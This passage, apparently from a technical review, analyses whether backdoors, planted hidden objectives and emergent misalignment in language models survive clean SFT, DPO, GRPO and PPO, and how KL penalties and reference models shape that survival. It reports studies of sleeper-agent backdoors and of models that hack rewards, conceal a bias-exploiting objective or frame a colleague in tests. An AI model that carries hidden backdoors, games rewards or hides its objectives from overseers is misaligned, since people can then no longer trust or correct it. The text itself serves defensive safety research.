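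Researchers who repeated the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study with Llama models found clearer evidence of silencing. The original study had reported that backdoors survive standard safety training. In the repeat, the backdoor replaced the answer with a repeated hostile phrase, and every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary helpful replies or on replies in the style of a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger.

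Whether the backdoor was removed depended on how it had been planted. The models differed in the optimizer used, either Adam or an alternative called SOAP, and in the source of the normal replies in the planting data. For some models, these replies came from a model that had first written out its reasoning, which was then deleted.

| Model | Optimizer used for planting | Normal replies written after reasoning | Result of helpful replies | Result of pirate replies |
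|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Adam | yes | mostly stopped | stopped |
| Llama, 70 billion | SOAP | yes | survived | stopped |
| Llama, 70 billion | Adam | no | survived | stopped |
| Llama, 8 billion | Adam | yes | survived | mostly stopped |
| Llama, 8 billion | Adam | no | survived | survived |

Pirate training had silenced the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained a pirate model to write normally again, the hostile phrase came back. This may be partly because they had mostly used low-rank training, which leaves the original weights intact. Sanderson and colleagues also used low-rank training for PPO.

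In some of the Llama runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and then returned as that training continued. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen. Because SFT has no reference term, a backdoor's return during tuning is not enough to show that a KL penalty restored it.

### Which differences explain the contrast

The content of the clean data explains more of these results than any other single factor. Zhang and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they put all their backdoored models through the same SFT and DPO. The safety data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicted the backdoor for answering them, and that backdoor was the only one that did not survive. The data had much less to do with writing gibberish or repeating a prompt, and those backdoors persisted.

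The same pattern appears between studies. Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues both took their DPO pairs from a public dataset of human harmlessness judgments. Training on this data silenced compliance with harmful requests but not the attacker's shell command.

Clean data can contradict a behaviour without including its trigger. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and 100 brought it below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This took far less data than the 100,000 clean examples in the experiment on harmful requests, though the models and backdoors were different.

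Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger for harmful answers still changed the replies after safety training, often making them incoherent. Their models may have been too weak to write coherent harmful answers, in which case the safety data did less to prevent such answers than it appears.

The agent experiments also show that clean training examples on the same subject as a backdoor are not enough to remove it. Hu and colleagues included tens of thousands of shell examples in SFT and used more shell tasks for GRPO, yet the planted command survived. Refusals may transfer easily to a harmful request with one extra sentence at the end, while learning the correct command for one file path may do less to weaken a strong link between another kind of path and the attacker's command. This is a guess, since neither study varied how much the clean examples differed from the triggered prompts.

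*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes a direct exception. The researchers planted backdoors that made models reproduce a fixed cryptographic key in code, and clean fine-tuning removed them even though the clean data did not address the trigger. They suggest that their backdoor was vulnerable because it lay far from the clean data, which is nearly the opposite of the coverage explanation. But their test required the model to reproduce the whole key exactly, so small errors in a long reply would count as successful removal. A backdoor that only has to produce a general type of behaviour can still work after much more damage.

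The stage at which the attacker plants a backdoor predicts less well whether it survives. Hu and colleagues' backdoor came from pretraining and survived, while Sanderson and colleagues' came from SFT and did not. But Zhang and colleagues also planted their backdoor for harmful answers in pretraining, and it disappeared, and several of the Llama backdoors came from fine-tuning and survived clean SFT.

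The amount of training used to plant each backdoor may explain some of the apparent effect of timing. Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned SFT examples, even at their highest dose of 4%. Hu and colleagues' main runs contained around 500,000 poisoned documents, judging from their smaller doses. The Llama researchers found that longer planting generally made a backdoor harder to remove. Yet their most durable backdoor came from the shortest planting run, which used 37 million tokens while the others used more than 100 million, so the amount of training did not by itself determine durability across different models and methods.

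ASR before clean training also predicts durability poorly. Zhan and colleagues' agents fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%, whereas Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent stayed near 50% per reply. Backdoors with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in log-odds, and the ASR does not show whether clean gradients will oppose the backdoor.

Learning rate clearly matters in some settings. Pirate training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ silenced the 70-billion-parameter Llama backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, silencing them took more than ten times as many steps. Some of these runs also damaged the models' other abilities, so a developer could not simply keep raising the rate.

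The learning rate might also help explain the two DPO results. Sanderson and colleagues trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶ in batches of 16 pairs. Hu and colleagues trained at 1 × 10⁻⁶ in batches of 128, which gave only about 220 updates. Their DPO stage may have been too gentle to change much outside the subject of its training data.

Gentle training cannot be the whole explanation, however. Before DPO, the same models had gone through roughly 11,000 SFT updates at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the backdoor was at full strength afterwards. GRPO also had little effect, although its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ was four times the one Sanderson and colleagues used when they silenced a backdoor with DPO. The algorithms differ too much for a strict comparison, but more training on clean data does not guarantee that a backdoor will be removed.

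### The missing test of β

In the published results, backdoors do not survive more reliably as the KL penalty gets stronger, so the KL coefficient alone does not determine whether a backdoor survives.

| Study and stage | β | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, GRPO (4 billion, file path) | 0.02 | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO (Qwen, 1.7 billion, 2% SFT poison) | 0.1 | over 90% | 0% |
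| Hu and colleagues, DPO (4 billion, file path) | 0.2 | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO (2% SFT poison) | 0.3 | over 90% | near 0% |

A backdoor stopped working under the strongest penalty in the table, and another survived under the weakest, so β alone does not predict survival across studies. β may still have an effect, because the studies also differ in their reward scales, models, data, triggers and planted behaviours.

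No published experiment seems to vary only β while using a poisoned model as the reference. The run by He and colleagues changed only β, and a small penalty drew the policy back toward its reference, but the reasoning model they used had no planted behaviour.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) is the closest poisoning study, but it tests the reverse case, where the reference is the clean model from before the attack and the poison is in the training data. It studied GRPO with untrusted participants supplying some of the replies used for training. A stronger KL penalty should have kept the poison out, but penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection, and they slowed learning when there was no attack. At these strengths, the penalty could not preserve clean behaviour when the data taught something else. Sanderson and colleagues' penalty similarly failed to preserve a backdoor during training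 on clean safety data.

Anyone who has the poisoned checkpoint could run the missing experiment without new pretraining, by repeating the GRPO stage at several values of β, including zero. This would take little compute, since the stage took about nine hours on four processors for Hu and colleagues' largest agent. The experiment would be most informative with two sets of tasks, one without the trigger and one with the trigger and equal rewards for clean and planted replies.

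## Hidden objectives that need no trigger

Some bad tendencies need no trigger word, like the cooking assistant's habit of steering people toward one brand of pan. Suppose it recommends that brand in 30% of its replies about frying. Unlike the penguin facts, these recommendations turn up on ordinary prompts, so clean post-training will sample many of them. The effect on the habit then depends mostly on whether the reward can detect them.

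In the log-odds formula, a 30% rate corresponds to −0.85. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the recommendations 0.1 lower than neutral advice, the optimal policy makes them 14% of the time. If the reward model scores both equally, the rate stays at 30% whatever β is. If it scores the recommendations 0.1 higher, the rate rises to 54%. Complete removal requires only 0.36 nats of KL divergence, compared with 4.6 for a 99% backdoor, so a reward model that does not detect the tendency is a greater danger than the KL penalty.

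The AI company Anthropic has released a version of Llama 3.3 70B that illustrates the worst case. Anthropic trained the model to exploit known biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal that it does so. Automated red-teaming, in which other AI systems search for bad behaviour, failed to uncover the objective. A reward model with the same biases would reward this behaviour.

### Five algorithms against three planted objectives

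An ongoing 2026 study tested how well five training algorithms remove hidden objectives and ranked them in a "suppression hierarchy". The researchers fine-tuned open models of 3, 4 and 20 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. The hint was code that seemed to grade the answer, metadata that listed the answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After training, the models chose the hinted answer 98% to 100% of the time and almost never mentioned the hint.

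Each of these objectives depends on a hint in the prompt, so they are not entirely free of triggers. But the cleanup data contained the same kinds of hint, paired with correct answers, so training always acted on the behaviour.

The table shows by how many percentage points each algorithm lowered the rate of hinted answers on unused questions. SDFT is a form of self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher.

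| Model (parameters) | Hint | SFT | GRPO | PPO | SDFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | grading code | 62.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | metadata | 73.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | authority | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | grading code | 93.3 | 53.1 | 49.7 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | metadata | 87.8 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
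| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | authority | 94.4 | 0 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | grading code | 89.0 | 0 | 1.5 | – | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | metadata | 87.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | authority | 90.0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2.0 |

SFT averaged 83 points. The two reinforcement learning methods averaged 13, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 98. DPO failed in eight of the nine conditions, averaging 1 point across them.

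SFT had no KL term. The GRPO and PPO runs had a KL penalty that discouraged drift from the planted model. The researchers suggest that this penalty may partly explain the weak result, but they did not vary it. They did vary β for DPO, using values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with two, five or ten passes through the data, on three combinations of model and hint. Of the 36 runs, 35 did not lower the rate, and the other lowered it by 0.6 points. If the reference model were keeping the behaviour in place, a hundredfold change in β should have made some difference.

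### When every sampled reply is bad

GRPO turns the rewards in a group of replies into scores, called advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to one question, and a correct answer earns 1 while the hinted answer earns 0. If one reply is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct reply gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training favours the correct answer. If all eight replies give the hinted answer, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on training. The same happens in PPO once the value network predicts a reward of zero.

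In every failed reinforcement learning run in the study, the logged advantages were zero at every step. That left the KL penalty as the only possible directed signal, but its gradient was also zero because the policy was still identical to its reference. The hinted answers persisted because nothing trained the policy away from them, and setting β to zero would not have helped.

The penalty has an effect once the policy has moved away from the reference. Suppose an earlier stage has cut the policy's rate of hinted answers to 90%, while the reference's rate is still 99.9%. About 43% of groups of eight will contain only hinted answers. In those groups the reward has no effect, and GRPO's k3 penalty raises the probability of each hinted reply with a weight of about 0.11 × β. At β = 0.04 that is 0.004, whereas the advantages in mixed groups are often around 1. The penalty therefore slows the cleanup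 only slightly, if the reward differs between the two kinds of answer.

Tiny differences in how often a model gives the hinted answer at the start can decide whether a run succeeds. If the model gives that answer 99% of the time, about 77 of 1,000 groups of eight replies will include at least one other answer. At 99.9%, about 8 groups will, and at 99.99%, fewer than 1 will on average.

This probably explains some of the study's erratic results. GRPO lowered the rate for the grading-code hint in Llama by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but did not lower it with a third. Before cleanup, the researchers sampled eight replies to each of 30 questions from the models for the first and third seeds, and at the usual sampling temperature neither model gave any answer other than the hinted one.

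Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, let GRPO remove the metadata objective completely in one setting with eight replies per group. The same approach failed with 16 replies per group. The researchers suggest that the extra replies diluted the signal, but more replies should make a different answer more likely to appear, so chance seems a simpler explanation.

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues), a follow-up study, used GRPO without a KL penalty (β = 0) on similar objectives. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate at which a hint changed a correct answer to the hinted one rose from 71.9% to 79.1%, and accuracy on questions without hints fell by half. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to remove the behaviour even without a KL penalty, though this run also damaged the model's abilities.

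In the 20-billion-parameter model, GRPO with β = 0 reduced the rate from 70.3% to 6.3%, whereas GRPO had achieved almost nothing on that model in the first study. The missing KL penalty may not fully explain the difference, because the planted behaviour was also less consistent in the follow-up, which gave GRPO more variation in reward to learn from.

A short round of SFT can supply the missing contrast. With this warm-up, GRPO brought the Qwen model's rate down to 1.2%. He, Jiang and colleagues developed a version of GRPO called PEARL, which starts some replies partway through a saved bad reply to train the policy to recover from it. PEARL reached 1.4% without a warm-up and kept accuracy higher.

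### How DPO can satisfy its loss and leave the behaviour

DPO has a different problem, which the suppression-hierarchy researchers call margin saturation. Its loss depends only on the replies in the training pairs, but the model may have thousands of other ways to misbehave.

Suppose the assistant's habit is now much stronger, and it recommends the pan in 98% of its replies to a question about eggs, with many different wordings. The training pair for this question contains one neutral reply and one recommendation. Training could change the probabilities like this:

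| Replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listed neutral reply | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Listed recommendation | 1% | 0.001% |
| All other recommendations | 97% | 97.9% |
| All other neutral replies | 1.99% | 2.0% |

The odds between the two listed replies have shifted by a factor of 10,000 relative to the reference, or 9.2 on a log scale. With β = 1, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.0001 and shrinks the gradient to about one five-thousandth of its initial strength. Training has effectively finished, yet the assistant still recommends the pan 97.9% of the time. SFT would keep raising the probability of the listed neutral reply, because that probability is only 0.1%, which gives a loss of 6.9.

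A lower β requires a larger shift before the loss flattens, but in a long reply, small changes per token add up to a large shift. At β = 0.1, a change of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens reduces the loss to 0.007.

This doesn't contradict the formula for DPO's optimal policy, which assumes that the preferences cover every possible reply. A short list of pairs leaves most replies unconstrained. The reference model doesn't keep the unlisted recommendations from changing either, because they never enter the loss.

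Saturation can also occur when the bad behaviour has only one wording, such as a single letter. If the odds in its favour are a million to one, reducing them by a factor of 10,000 brings the loss close to zero at β = 1, but the model still produces the behaviour 99% of the time. A much smaller β should help, so DPO's failure even at β = 0.01 suggests that unlisted replies were the bigger problem, unless training stopped too early.

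The 20-billion-parameter results are harder to interpret because the logged DPO loss fell to −7.70, and the standard DPO loss is never negative. Those runs must have used another loss or logged another quantity, so they are weak evidence about ordinary DPO. They include DPO's one success, on the metadata objective, where the rate of hinted answers fell to 31%. A second round of DPO on ordinary question-answering data then raised the rate to 90.5%. A KL pull toward the reference model could explain the increase if the second round still used the planted model as its reference, but not if it used the cleaned one.

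Later SFT on ordinary data instead lowered the rate by an average of 36 points across the five cleanup methods, even where the cleanup had failed.

After SFT, the cleaned models chose the hinted answer about as often as models that had never had the objective planted. The researchers conclude that SFT erased the objectives, but the rates could also match if SFT only suppressed the tendency. In the follow-up, training a model cleaned with SFT on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised its rate of choosing the hinted answer from 6% to 11.5%.

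### A broad disposition reverses the ranking

He, Jiang and colleagues also studied a disposition with no specific trigger. They fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which produced *emergent misalignment*, or broad misbehaviour caused by narrow bad training. The model gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions unrelated to code. Because there was no trigger to target, the researchers used 500 general safety prompts for the cleanup.

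SFT reduced the rate to 3.6%, and GRPO to 0.25%. When the researchers trained the cleaned models on the insecure code again, the rate after 6,000 examples was 17.4% for the model cleaned with SFT and 4.9% for the one cleaned with GRPO and a warm-up.

GRPO probably did better here because more groups of replies provided a training signal. If 30% of replies are bad, about 94% of groups of eight contain both good and bad ones. The reward also came from a judge model that could recognize misalignment directly. The suppression hierarchy therefore seems to depend on both the algorithm and how consistently the model misbehaves.

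SFT's effect can also be narrow. In another test, SFT against hint-following left a separate, date-triggered backdoor working 86% of the time. GRPO after a warm-up on the same data reduced that rate to 41.5%, slightly below the 45.5% measured in the original model, but only when training could change all the weights. With low-rank training, the backdoor still worked 89.5% of the time.

### Misbehaviour that remains in some contexts

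Safety training can remove a broad disposition in the situations the training covers but leave it in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 with models that had learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models had also become misaligned in other ways. RLHF on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

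Coverage is the most likely reason. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists diverse safety training among the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced a weaker form of the effect with SFT alone. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On standard questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, like the code in the earlier training data, about 0.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

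Mixing the two kinds of data left much more misalignment in the model. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

Both experiments produced this pattern without a KL penalty. A broad tendency came to behave like a backdoor triggered by ordinary features of the context. Testers who see only clean chat results could then adopt the model as a reference for later training, where the KL penalty would favour keeping the misbehaviour on agent tasks if the reward does not detect it.

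### Reversion toward pretraining

Models can also return to old behaviour when the training objective has no reference model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this *elasticity* in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and compare how quickly it loses its fit to two datasets when trained on a small amount of new data. In their theorem, each fit deteriorates at a rate inversely proportional to the size of its dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would deteriorate roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

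The theorem assumes that the model is fitted to all the datasets together. Fine-tuning usually fits it only to the new data, so the theorem is closer to an analogy for fine-tuning than to a prediction about it.

In experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each to imitate the replies of the others. Moving back to an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. In a second test, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe or positive examples and then on up to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training deteriorated faster at the start of the second. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

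*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes reversion mainly to training examples whose targets differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions.

More recent work questions whether the rebound is really directed at pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how each SFT step changes the share of aligned replies. One part of the change comes from the new data, and the other is a rebound away from the model's current behaviour. In their simplest case, the rebound is proportional to

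−(aligned share × concentration of aligned replies) + (misaligned share × concentration of misaligned replies)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group, so it is high when a few replies dominate. If both concentrations are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 for a model that is 90% aligned and +0.4 for one that is 10% aligned. Raising the concentration of aligned replies to 0.8 changes the first figure to −0.67. The rebound can therefore go in either direction, and repetitive training data makes it stronger.

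Huang, Chen and Dong also found that models aligned faster the second time, after other training had undone the first alignment. The first alignment had left a trace even though the behaviour had changed back. A simple return to the pretrained model would not explain the faster realignment.

As with the Llama backdoors, if a hidden disposition returns during later tuning, that therefore does not prove the KL penalty brought it back. If the disposition comes from pretraining and the reference is a safety-trained model, the penalty works against its return.

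### How well planted objectives represent natural ones

The suppression-hierarchy researchers acknowledge that their test was artificial. The cleanup data matched the planting data and contained the same hints, which gave SFT an unusually good chance of overwriting the behaviour. In practice, developers may not know that a disposition exists, let alone what brings it out. Planted behaviours can also be fragile, and some disappear after almost any fine-tuning, so removing one may be weak evidence that the method works.

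The artificial setup probably also made reinforcement learning look worse. Planting a behaviour until it appears in every reply removes the variety that GRPO needs. The insecure-code experiment suggests that a natural tendency that appears in a third of replies would not have this problem.

However, GPT-OSS, the largest model in the study, already chose the hinted answer between 88.5% and 98% of the time before any planting. Planting raised this by at most about 10 points, yet SFT still removed most of the behaviour and reinforcement learning removed almost none. The failure mechanisms also do not depend on where a behaviour came from. When all replies in a group earn equal rewards, the rewards cancel whether the habit was planted or natural, although a natural habit may less often make every reply in a group bad.

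Natural misalignment may also tend to be broader than most planted objectives. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment achieved a lower loss and withstood disturbances better than narrow misalignment, which is confined to the training topic. Models could learn the narrow version when a KL loss was added. A KL term can therefore affect how widely a bad tendency spreads, as well as whether it survives.

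Researchers could avoid some of these problems by letting misalignment develop through a realistic process. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) argue that a good test model should have a plausible training history, because its internal representations are then more likely to match those of a naturally misaligned model. They tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' results with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one evaluation but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others. These uneven results help explain why researchers still plant objectives when they want a controlled comparison.

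Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using ordinary instruction-tuned models as references. They generally saw more misalignment without the penalty, but not consistently. For example, Olmo 7B's overall score was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

In a separate set of runs, the team first trained the models on documents describing the exploits. This made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The team set β to zero during reinforcement learning, but a KL penalty would have anchored those two models to versions of themselves that were already more misaligned.

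## Removing, loosening or replacing the anchor

A developer who distrusts the reference model can weaken or remove the KL penalty, compute it against a different model, or change which prompts it applies to. Only some of these changes create training pressure against a behaviour the policy already has.

### Lowering β or dropping the penalty

A lower β reduces the penalty on each nat of divergence, so a reward against the bad behaviour can remove more of it. But lowering β doesn't create such a reward. If the reward doesn't depend on penguin facts, even a tiny penalty still favours keeping them at the reference model's rate of 99%.

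The cost is weaker protection against errors in the reward. Suppose the marmalade assistant has a third kind of reply, a page of repeated text, which the reference gives once in a million times. The reward model scores penguin facts at 0 and clean replies at 1, but wrongly gives the repeated text a 3. The optimal policy on marmalade prompts is then:

| β | Penguin fact | Clean reply | Repeated text |
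|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.6% | 21.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.23 | 44.5% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 25.8% | 56.9% |
| 0.1 | about 0% | 0.002% | 99.998% |

No choice of β fixes this assistant. Clean replies peak at about 35% because a strong penalty preserves the backdoor and a weak one lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistake. In practice, the reply that exploits this mistake is so rare that training may never sample it, and small update steps also slow the policy's drift toward it.

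### Safety training that moved further from its reference

In February 2026, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, reported a benefit of a lower β. They wanted safety training to survive whatever fine-tuning a later developer might do. Their method, FRPO, changes the reward part of the objective. Instead of the policy's own average reward, it maximizes the lowest average reward of any policy within a set KL divergence of it. For each prompt, the reward term becomes

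−λ × ln [ average of exp(−reward/λ) ]

When λ is small, the worst replies dominate this average. Suppose 99 replies in 100 earn a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The ordinary average is 0.99, but the formula gives 0.82 at λ = 0.2. A rare bad reply therefore matters much more than in GRPO. FRPO keeps the usual KL penalty toward the model from before safety training.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models for safety on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. In one comparison, they varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, during the safety stage. Models trained with a smaller β moved further from the reference and kept a higher safety reward after the later fine-tuning. This held only up to a certain divergence, beyond which the safety stage itself began to reduce the helpfulness or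 variety of the models' replies. The researchers explain that a strong penalty confines the search to a small region around the reference, which may not contain a policy whose reward holds up under further changes.

The result is relevant to bad dispositions because the original Mistral model, which served as the reference, had no strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the reward opposed the reference's behavior. Allowing more drift made the correction more durable. The main experiments used a target divergence of about 0.1 nats per token. Over a 500-token reply that is 50 nats, far more than the 4.6 nats needed to remove a backdoor that fires 99% of the time.

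But the comparison doesn't show that lowering β would help ordinary GRPO in the same way, since FRPO explicitly optimises for durable policies. Changing the objective had a large effect even at a fixed β. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on mathematics with β = 0.0001 and then fine-tuned them on code. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 73.0% to 42.3% for the model trained with GRPO, and to 64.5% for the one trained with FRPO at λ = 2, which also started at 73.0%. None of the models had a planted backdoor. FRPO should also make any behaviour the reward favours harder to remove later, which would be a drawback if that behaviour were unwanted.

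### Resetting the reference

Some developers replace the frozen reference with a recent checkpoint of the policy. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the penalty then pulls the policy toward that checkpoint.

If training reaches its optimum between resets, each round lowers the log-odds of the bad behaviour by Δ/β. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.3, the assistant's penguin rate falls from 99% to 78%, then to 11%, and after a third round to 0.45%. A single round at β = 0.1 would give the same result. Repeated resets therefore have the same effect as a lower β, and the same drawback. In the example with repeated text, three rounds at β = 0.3 would leave the model producing almost nothing but repeated text.

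A reset also preserves whatever behavior the checkpoint still has. Suppose the company resets the reference after the second round, when 11% of marmalade replies have a penguin fact, and then trains with a reward that ignores penguins. The optimal policy for this stage would include a penguin fact in 11% of marmalade replies, compared with 99% under the original reference. The reset therefore protects the progress made so far, but the penalty now discourages removing the remaining penguin facts. If the policy has learned to exploit its tests by then, the penalty will discourage it from unlearning that too.

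The timing of a reset therefore matters more than the reset itself. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor stayed inactive during PPO when the reference was the model produced by clean DPO. This fits the reasoning, but they did not run the same stage with the poisoned model as the reference. Nobody seems to have tested resets directly on a backdoored model.

Resets also make the logs harder to interpret. In the three rounds above, the divergence on marmalade prompts would reach 0.50, 1.02 and 0.10 nats, but the final policy is 4.56 nats from the original model. To measure the total change, a developer has to keep the first reference and compare the policy with that as well.

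### Several references at once

Another option is to penalize divergence from two or more models, giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this is equivalent to using one combined reference:

combined reference(reply) = reference₁(reply)^weight₁ × reference₂(reply)^weight₂ / F

This is a weighted geometric mean, and F rescales it so that the probabilities add up to one. The equivalence holds because the KL divergence contains a logarithm, and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product. The reward then tilts the combined reference exactly as it would a single model.

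Suppose the company adds a second reference that gives penguin facts in 0.1% of marmalade replies. The log-odds of penguin facts are 4.60 under the first reference and −6.91 under the second. If the references have equal weight and penguin facts don't affect the reward, the optimal policy's log-odds are the average of the two, −1.16, so it gives penguin facts in about 24% of marmalade replies.

This calculation assumes only two possible replies, one with a penguin fact and one without. It also works for many replies if the two models divide their probability in the same way within each group. Real models word their replies differently, and the geometric mean gives more weight to replies that both are fairly likely to write. The models' overlap in each group can be measured by multiplying their within-group probabilities for each reply, taking the square root, and adding up the results. If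 this overlap is 0.9 for clean replies but only 0.1 for penguin replies, the rate falls from 24% to about 3%. If the overlaps are swapped, it rises to 74%.

The result also depends on how the references are combined. An earlier approximation by Le and colleagues gives a harmonic mean, while putting the reference first in the KL divergence gives an ordinary average.

| Objective | Combined reference | Replies with a penguin fact |
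|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ reference), exact optimum | geometric mean | 24% |
| KL(policy ‖ reference), earlier approximation | harmonic mean | 9% |
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | arithmetic mean | 50% |

The first two figures depend on the two-reply assumption, but the third doesn't, because averaging probabilities gives the same total however each model words its replies.

At the exact optimum, a reference that almost never shows a behaviour suppresses that behaviour without eliminating it. If the second model gave penguin facts only once in a million replies, the combined rate would be 1%. A correct technique that only the first model has learned also becomes less likely, unless the reward favours it. With the original pair of models, giving the suspect reference a weight of 0.25 lowers the rate of penguin facts to 1.7%, and a weight of 0.75 raises it to 85%.

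A second reference helps only if it doesn't share the problem. Two models tuned from the same poisoned ancestor might both give penguin facts 99% of the time, and so would their geometric mean. Running an extra frozen model also takes memory and compute. The theorem was motivated by variety and by using the many available open models, not by security, so there is no experimental evidence that several references would dilute a real backdoor.

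### A clean teacher for a poisoned model

If developers have a model they trust, they can use it as the only anchor. The policy starts out poisoned, and the KL term pulls it toward the trusted model's clean behaviour. If training used no reward and covered all the prompts, the penguin rate would fall to the clean model's. The two models may already agree on prompts without the trigger, and the KL term would then have little effect there.

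Researchers first developed this kind of repair for image classifiers. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) uses a teacher network to guide the fine-tuning of a poisoned network on a small clean dataset. The poisoned network, as the student, learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarize where in an image each layer responds most strongly. Like a KL penalty toward a better model, this pulls the compromised model toward the better one, but it compares attention maps instead of outputs. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that Neural Attention Distillation left a noticeable attack success rate (ASR) and reduced accuracy. Its own method also matches the relations between attention maps from different layers, which lowered ASR by up to 94.85% compared with Neural Attention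 Distillation across six attacks.

For a large language model, a trusted teacher of the same size may not exist. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) therefore trains a small language model on clean data and uses it to guide the poisoned large model, matching internal features as well as outputs. The repaired models were about 96% accurate at labelling film reviews as positive or negative. With one kind of trigger, the remaining ASR was 2.2%, 6.3% and 7.0% in three models. A classifier with a 4% error rate would show an ASR of a few percent by chance, so little of the backdoor seems to be left. With another attack, triggered by the wording of the instruction, the ASR was 10.7%, 5.0% and 33.7%, and the last figure is too high to be explained by ordinary errors.

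Sorting reviews into two classes is a much easier test than open-ended writing. A small teacher can label a review nearly as well as a large model, but it can't write equally good code or advice, so a strong pull toward its replies would probably make the larger model worse. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the KL term toward a clean model, both misalignment and task performance fell. Training the teacher also takes data. *BeDKD* (2025) criticizes an earlier method that uses a small clean teacher because it relies on a large clean dataset from the same task, which a developer may not have.

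Some later methods don't need a clean model. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026) argues that earlier repair methods often require a known trigger or a clean reference, or fine-tune too aggressively to suit a general language model. Its tests suggest that a network stores the link between trigger and response redundantly. If so, changing only a few parts of the network could leave the backdoor working.

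Follow-up training can also undo a repair. After removing a backdoor, developers often fine-tune the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that this can bring the backdoor back. Developers therefore have to measure the attack success rate again after the last stage of training.

### Distillation into a fresh model

A clean anchor can correct a model's replies without removing what produced the old ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with skills they wanted models to lose. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the unwanted skill, and a second, clean model on the English text alone.

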